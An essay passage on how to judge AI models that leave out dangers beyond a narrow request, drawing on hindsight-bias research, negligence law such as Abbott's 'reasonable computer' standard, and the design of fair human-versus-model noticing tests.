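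*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more recent experiment in which people judged the actual outcome 61% likely under hindsight instructions and 50% likely under foresight instructions. Those who started with the hindsight instructions lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when they switched to foresight, although they already knew the outcome. Asking reviewers to judge a case as it looked beforehand may therefore help reduce hindsight bias.

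Hindsight bias appears on some measures but not others. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them, but they also remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcomes than they had been. A reviewer could likewise sincerely but wrongly remember having been suspicious all along.

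People who test AI models are especially prone to this problem. Trainers who run the same medical simulation repeatedly find it hard to recall how the case looked the first time, and someone who has hidden a threat in a test file is in much the same position. They could better judge how obvious the threat is by mixing the file with ordinary ones and giving them all to people who don't know that any contains a threat.

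### Four possible standards

People could compare an assistant with an ordinary attentive person, a trained professional, the best system available, or what it reports when someone asks it an open question. Lawyers have thought longest about the first three, because courts must decide when someone who failed to prevent harm was negligent, meaning that they did not take reasonable care.

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) traces the standard of an ordinary attentive person to an English case of 1837, in which the court refused to judge a defendant of low intelligence by his own abilities, as he had argued it should. A common standard saves courts from measuring each person's capacities and lets everyone else count on normal conduct. It would also suit users of AI, who can't be expected to know each model's weaknesses.

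"As well as an ordinary person" is an unclear standard for an assistant, because jurors imagine that ordinary people notice almost everything, while people in experiments often run past a fight without noticing it. An assistant that did no better than the people in the experiments would be little use as a safeguard. Most people also cannot read a medical scan or a set of company accounts, so there is no ordinary performance to match for much of the material that people give to assistants.

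If someone uses an assistant instead of a trained professional, such as a radiologist, they are worse off whenever it misses something the professional would have caught. A radiologist who works with the assistant may also do worse if its advice is wrong. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or a colleague.

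But if we expected an AI assistant only to match professionals, we would excuse errors that are easy to prevent, such as missing the breast tumour that almost every radiologist found when given a list of abnormalities. Courts have sometimes held a profession to a higher standard than its usual practice. In *Helling v. Carey*, a 1974 case that Abbott cites, the Supreme Court of Washington held that ophthalmologists' usual practice did not excuse a failure to test for glaucoma.

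Abbott's main proposal is to judge people against computers once computers are safer and practical to use. For example, a driver going 40 miles an hour might hit a child who runs into the road 150 feet ahead. If the automated version of the same car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human driver could have stopped in time. The harm to the child is the same whether a person or a computer was driving. Abbott would make exceptions if no such system existed, the driver could not get one, it cost too much or there was another strong reason to use a person. Eventually, computers would also be judged against other computers.

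Comparing an AI assistant with its rivals is attractive because a better rival proves that better performance was possible. It is less clear which rival should count. Abbott mentions the customary, average or safest technology, and these can perform very differently. In Shin's main test, four models mentioned the danger in 30% of their focused reports on average, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did so in nearly all of its reports on a smaller set. A model that mentioned half of the dangers would meet a standard set by the average model but not one set by the safest.

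The best system also depends on the situation. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a person in general but only half as safe on ice, and argues that courts should compare what each would have done on the ice. An assistant that is excellent at spotting dangerous drug combinations may likewise be poor at spotting grooming. If "best" means only the highest hit rate, a system that raises an alarm about everything could qualify.

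Later legal writers disagree about how much the law needs to change. Abbott (2020), in *Reasonable Robots*, kept the proposal to judge AI by what it does instead of how it was designed. Rachum-Twaig (2020) argues that neither negligence nor product liability fits AI-based robots, whose actions can be almost impossible to foresee. That argument is weaker for the omissions in Shin's experiments, because once a test has shown that a model leaves out dangers when the request is narrow, its maker can foresee that it will do so again.

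In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, Casey (2019) considers drastic changes to liability unnecessary. The title plays on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a legal doctrine that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident alone. A missed harm seldom supports that inference, because careful observers miss things too.

Shin proposes that a system built for a narrow task should be required to report other dangers at least a fixed fraction as often as it does when asked openly about the same material. This avoids arguments about what is possible, because the system has already shown that it can report the danger. Testing only the requested task would not reveal that a system leaves out dangers. GPT-4o completed the nodule work-up in 88% of its focused reports, most of which left out the danger.

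However, this standard can reward an assistant for noticing less. Suppose that assistant X mentions every danger when asked openly and 80% of them when the request is narrow, while assistant Y mentions 40% either way. Y gets a perfect score, although it misses three times as many dangers as X in ordinary use. A developer could also improve a model's score by making it mention fewer dangers when asked openly.

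The right comparison depends on who is asking, but each one requires a count of false alarms. A hospital deciding whether to let an assistant replace a second reader needs to compare the assistant with that reader. A developer deciding what to fix learns more from the gap between open and narrow reports, because it shows how many omissions a different instruction might prevent. For a victim who wants to know whether the harm was avoidable, the most relevant comparison is with the best available system.

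### Which limits excuse a miss

People sometimes fail to recognize harm because they don't have enough information. A bruise on a toddler's shin may come from a fall or a kick, and no observer can tell which from the bruise alone. An AI model can be excused for not reaching a conclusion in such a case, just as a doctor can, but neither can always be excused for staying silent, because both can ask a question.

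Missing context is often a better excuse for an AI assistant than for a person. A nursery worker who sees a child every day may know that the child has become withdrawn, while an assistant may have only one message from a parent. It can't examine the child, call the child's grandmother or check again the next day. But this excuse doesn't apply if the warning sign is on page 40 of a document the user uploaded.

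When harm is rare, any observer has reason to want stronger evidence before raising an alarm. That excuses some of what people miss, but people also search less thoroughly after many harmless cases. A model that receives each file in a new conversation hasn't just looked at a thousand harmless ones, so it has no similar reason to cut its search short.

Tiredness, hurry and too short a glance are even weaker excuses for a model, because it doesn't get tired and the text remains available to it. A limit on how much the model may write is a rough equivalent, as is a system that shrinks a picture until a small detail disappears. But a developer or user chose those settings, so they explain a miss without excusing the whole system.

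AI models also have weaknesses that people mostly lack. They can be poor at finding what someone has deleted from a document, even when they are also given the original. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) warns that the same model can give very different answers to the same question, so running it again may catch a miss that was due to chance.

A second copy of a model won't catch what the model misses every time. If two radiologists each miss 30% of tumours and their mistakes are independent, only 9% of tumours will be missed by both. Two copies of a model that misses 30% may still miss 30% together, because they have the same blind spot. Radiologists' mistakes are not fully independent, since some tumours are hard for everyone to see, but a second copy is still likely to add less than a second person.

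An assistant may also have nobody suitable to tell. A radiologist reports to the patient's doctor, but an assistant can often reply only to the user, who may be the person causing the harm. If a thief uploads accounts and the assistant notices signs of theft in them, a test that looks for a warning in the reply measures whether the assistant chose to tell the thief, which is a decision the radiologist doesn't face.

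### Building a fair human baseline

A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same task under stated conditions. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of papers that introduce tests for language models, found that 146 papers gave a human baseline and 305 did not. The baselines that do exist are often weak. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual faults, which include small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no measure of uncertainty.

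The people an AI assistant is compared with should depend on the standard it is expected to meet. In a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which suits comparisons with an ordinary person. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, instead used 24 people with directly relevant research experience and gave them the same time limits and computing budgets as the models.

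*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, which would be a mistake in a test of noticing. If each professional has a 30% chance of noticing a danger, there is a 51% chance that at least one of two will notice it and an 83% chance that at least one of five will. A model given a single run could notice more often than any of the five and still fall well below that baseline.

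Romero and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which a language model uses a smaller group's results on a question to estimate how the whole world's population would do. Their best versions made only small errors on educational and reasoning tests. The method would be riskier for estimating what people notice, because the model has learned from text by people who tend to overestimate what they would notice.

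*CogGym* (2026), a system for comparing people and models, turns one description of an experiment into both a prompt for the model and a web page for people, with the same instructions and answer options. Identical wording doesn't guarantee equal conditions, because a task may still be harder for one side for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's distinction between performance, what an observer does on a test, and competence, what they are able to do. A doctor who dislikes typing might notice a danger and not write it down, and a model might fail to mention one because of a limit on its answer.

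A fair test of noticing could work as follows:

1. Researchers prepare files that contain a serious harm, and matching files that do not. Neither the people nor the models have seen them before.
2. They randomly assign each person to a narrow or an open instruction. The open one asks for anything important and does not name the harm.
3. Each person reads several harmless files and then, at the end, either one with a harm or its harmless match. The models get the same files in the same order, in a fresh conversation for each simulated participant, and the researchers repeat this several times.
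4. Everyone has the same tools and answers in the same format. Some people have the time they would get at work, and others as long as they like.
5. Graders who don't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer decide whether it mentions the harm.
6. The researchers then ask people directly what they noticed. They put the direct question to the model in a separate conversation, which shows whether it can recognise the harm but not whether it did so earlier.

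At the second step, the researchers can give a model the same file under both instructions, because it won't remember the other attempt. A person would remember, so the researchers have to compare two groups of people, which takes more participants. They would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in noticing from 20% with a narrow instruction to 35% with an open one.

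The fourth step can't be done perfectly, because a minute is a very different amount of time for a person and a model. The researchers could at least test people under two time limits to see how much of the human miss rate comes from haste.

They should also publish enough detail for others to judge the comparison. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, and much of it applies here. A report should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It should also give the uncertainty in their scores and any important differences between the human and AI tests.

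### Why two published rates cannot be ranked

In the experiment by Kates and colleagues, 21.7% of physicians marked a stray sentence about a patient's normal pupils. GPT-4o mentioned a grave danger in 8% of its focused reports on scans. The two experiments differ in almost every respect that matters, so these figures don't show that physicians notice nearly three times as much as the model.

| | Physicians | GPT-4o |
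|---|---|---|
| Unrequested item | Normal eye examination | Life-threatening condition |
| Instruction | Describe any abnormalities | Give a detailed work-up of the nodule |
| Time | Three minutes per report | No comparable limit |
| What counted | Any mark or comment on the page | A mention in the answer |
| Each answer came from | A different person, all with the same sentence | The same model, with a different description |
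| Open condition | None | Report all significant findings |

The physicians' instruction was closer to the model's open instruction, under which GPT-4o mentioned practically every danger. Comparing the physicians' 21.7% with the model's 100% would reverse the ranking but be no fairer, because the physicians had little reason to report a normal eye examination. Before the experiment, people told to look for the inserted text found it easily. This shows that the text was visible, but not how many physicians would have mentioned it if asked to report anything odd.

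The numbers are also uncertain. With only 46 physicians, their true rate could be from about 12% to 36%. The model's true rate could be from about 3% to 17% if its 64 answers were independent, but the descriptions shared many parts, so the range should be wider. When Shin repeated the test and had the judges read whole answers, the model's rate rose to about 20%, which nearly eliminates the difference from the physicians.

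Researchers could compare physicians and a model properly by giving both the same reports, with the same urgent finding inserted. They would ask half the physicians about one condition and the other half for everything important, and would give the model both requests. Suppose the physicians mentioned the finding 30% of the time with the narrow request and 80% with the open one, while the model mentioned it 10% and 100% of the time. The model would be better at finding the danger but less likely to mention it when asked about something else. A physician using the model should then ask the open question, and its developer should work on when it mentions findings outside the request.

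Another group of physicians could read the reports along with the model's narrow answer. If they mentioned the danger less often than physicians who read the reports without that answer, the assistant would be making their work less safe, even if it performed well by itself.
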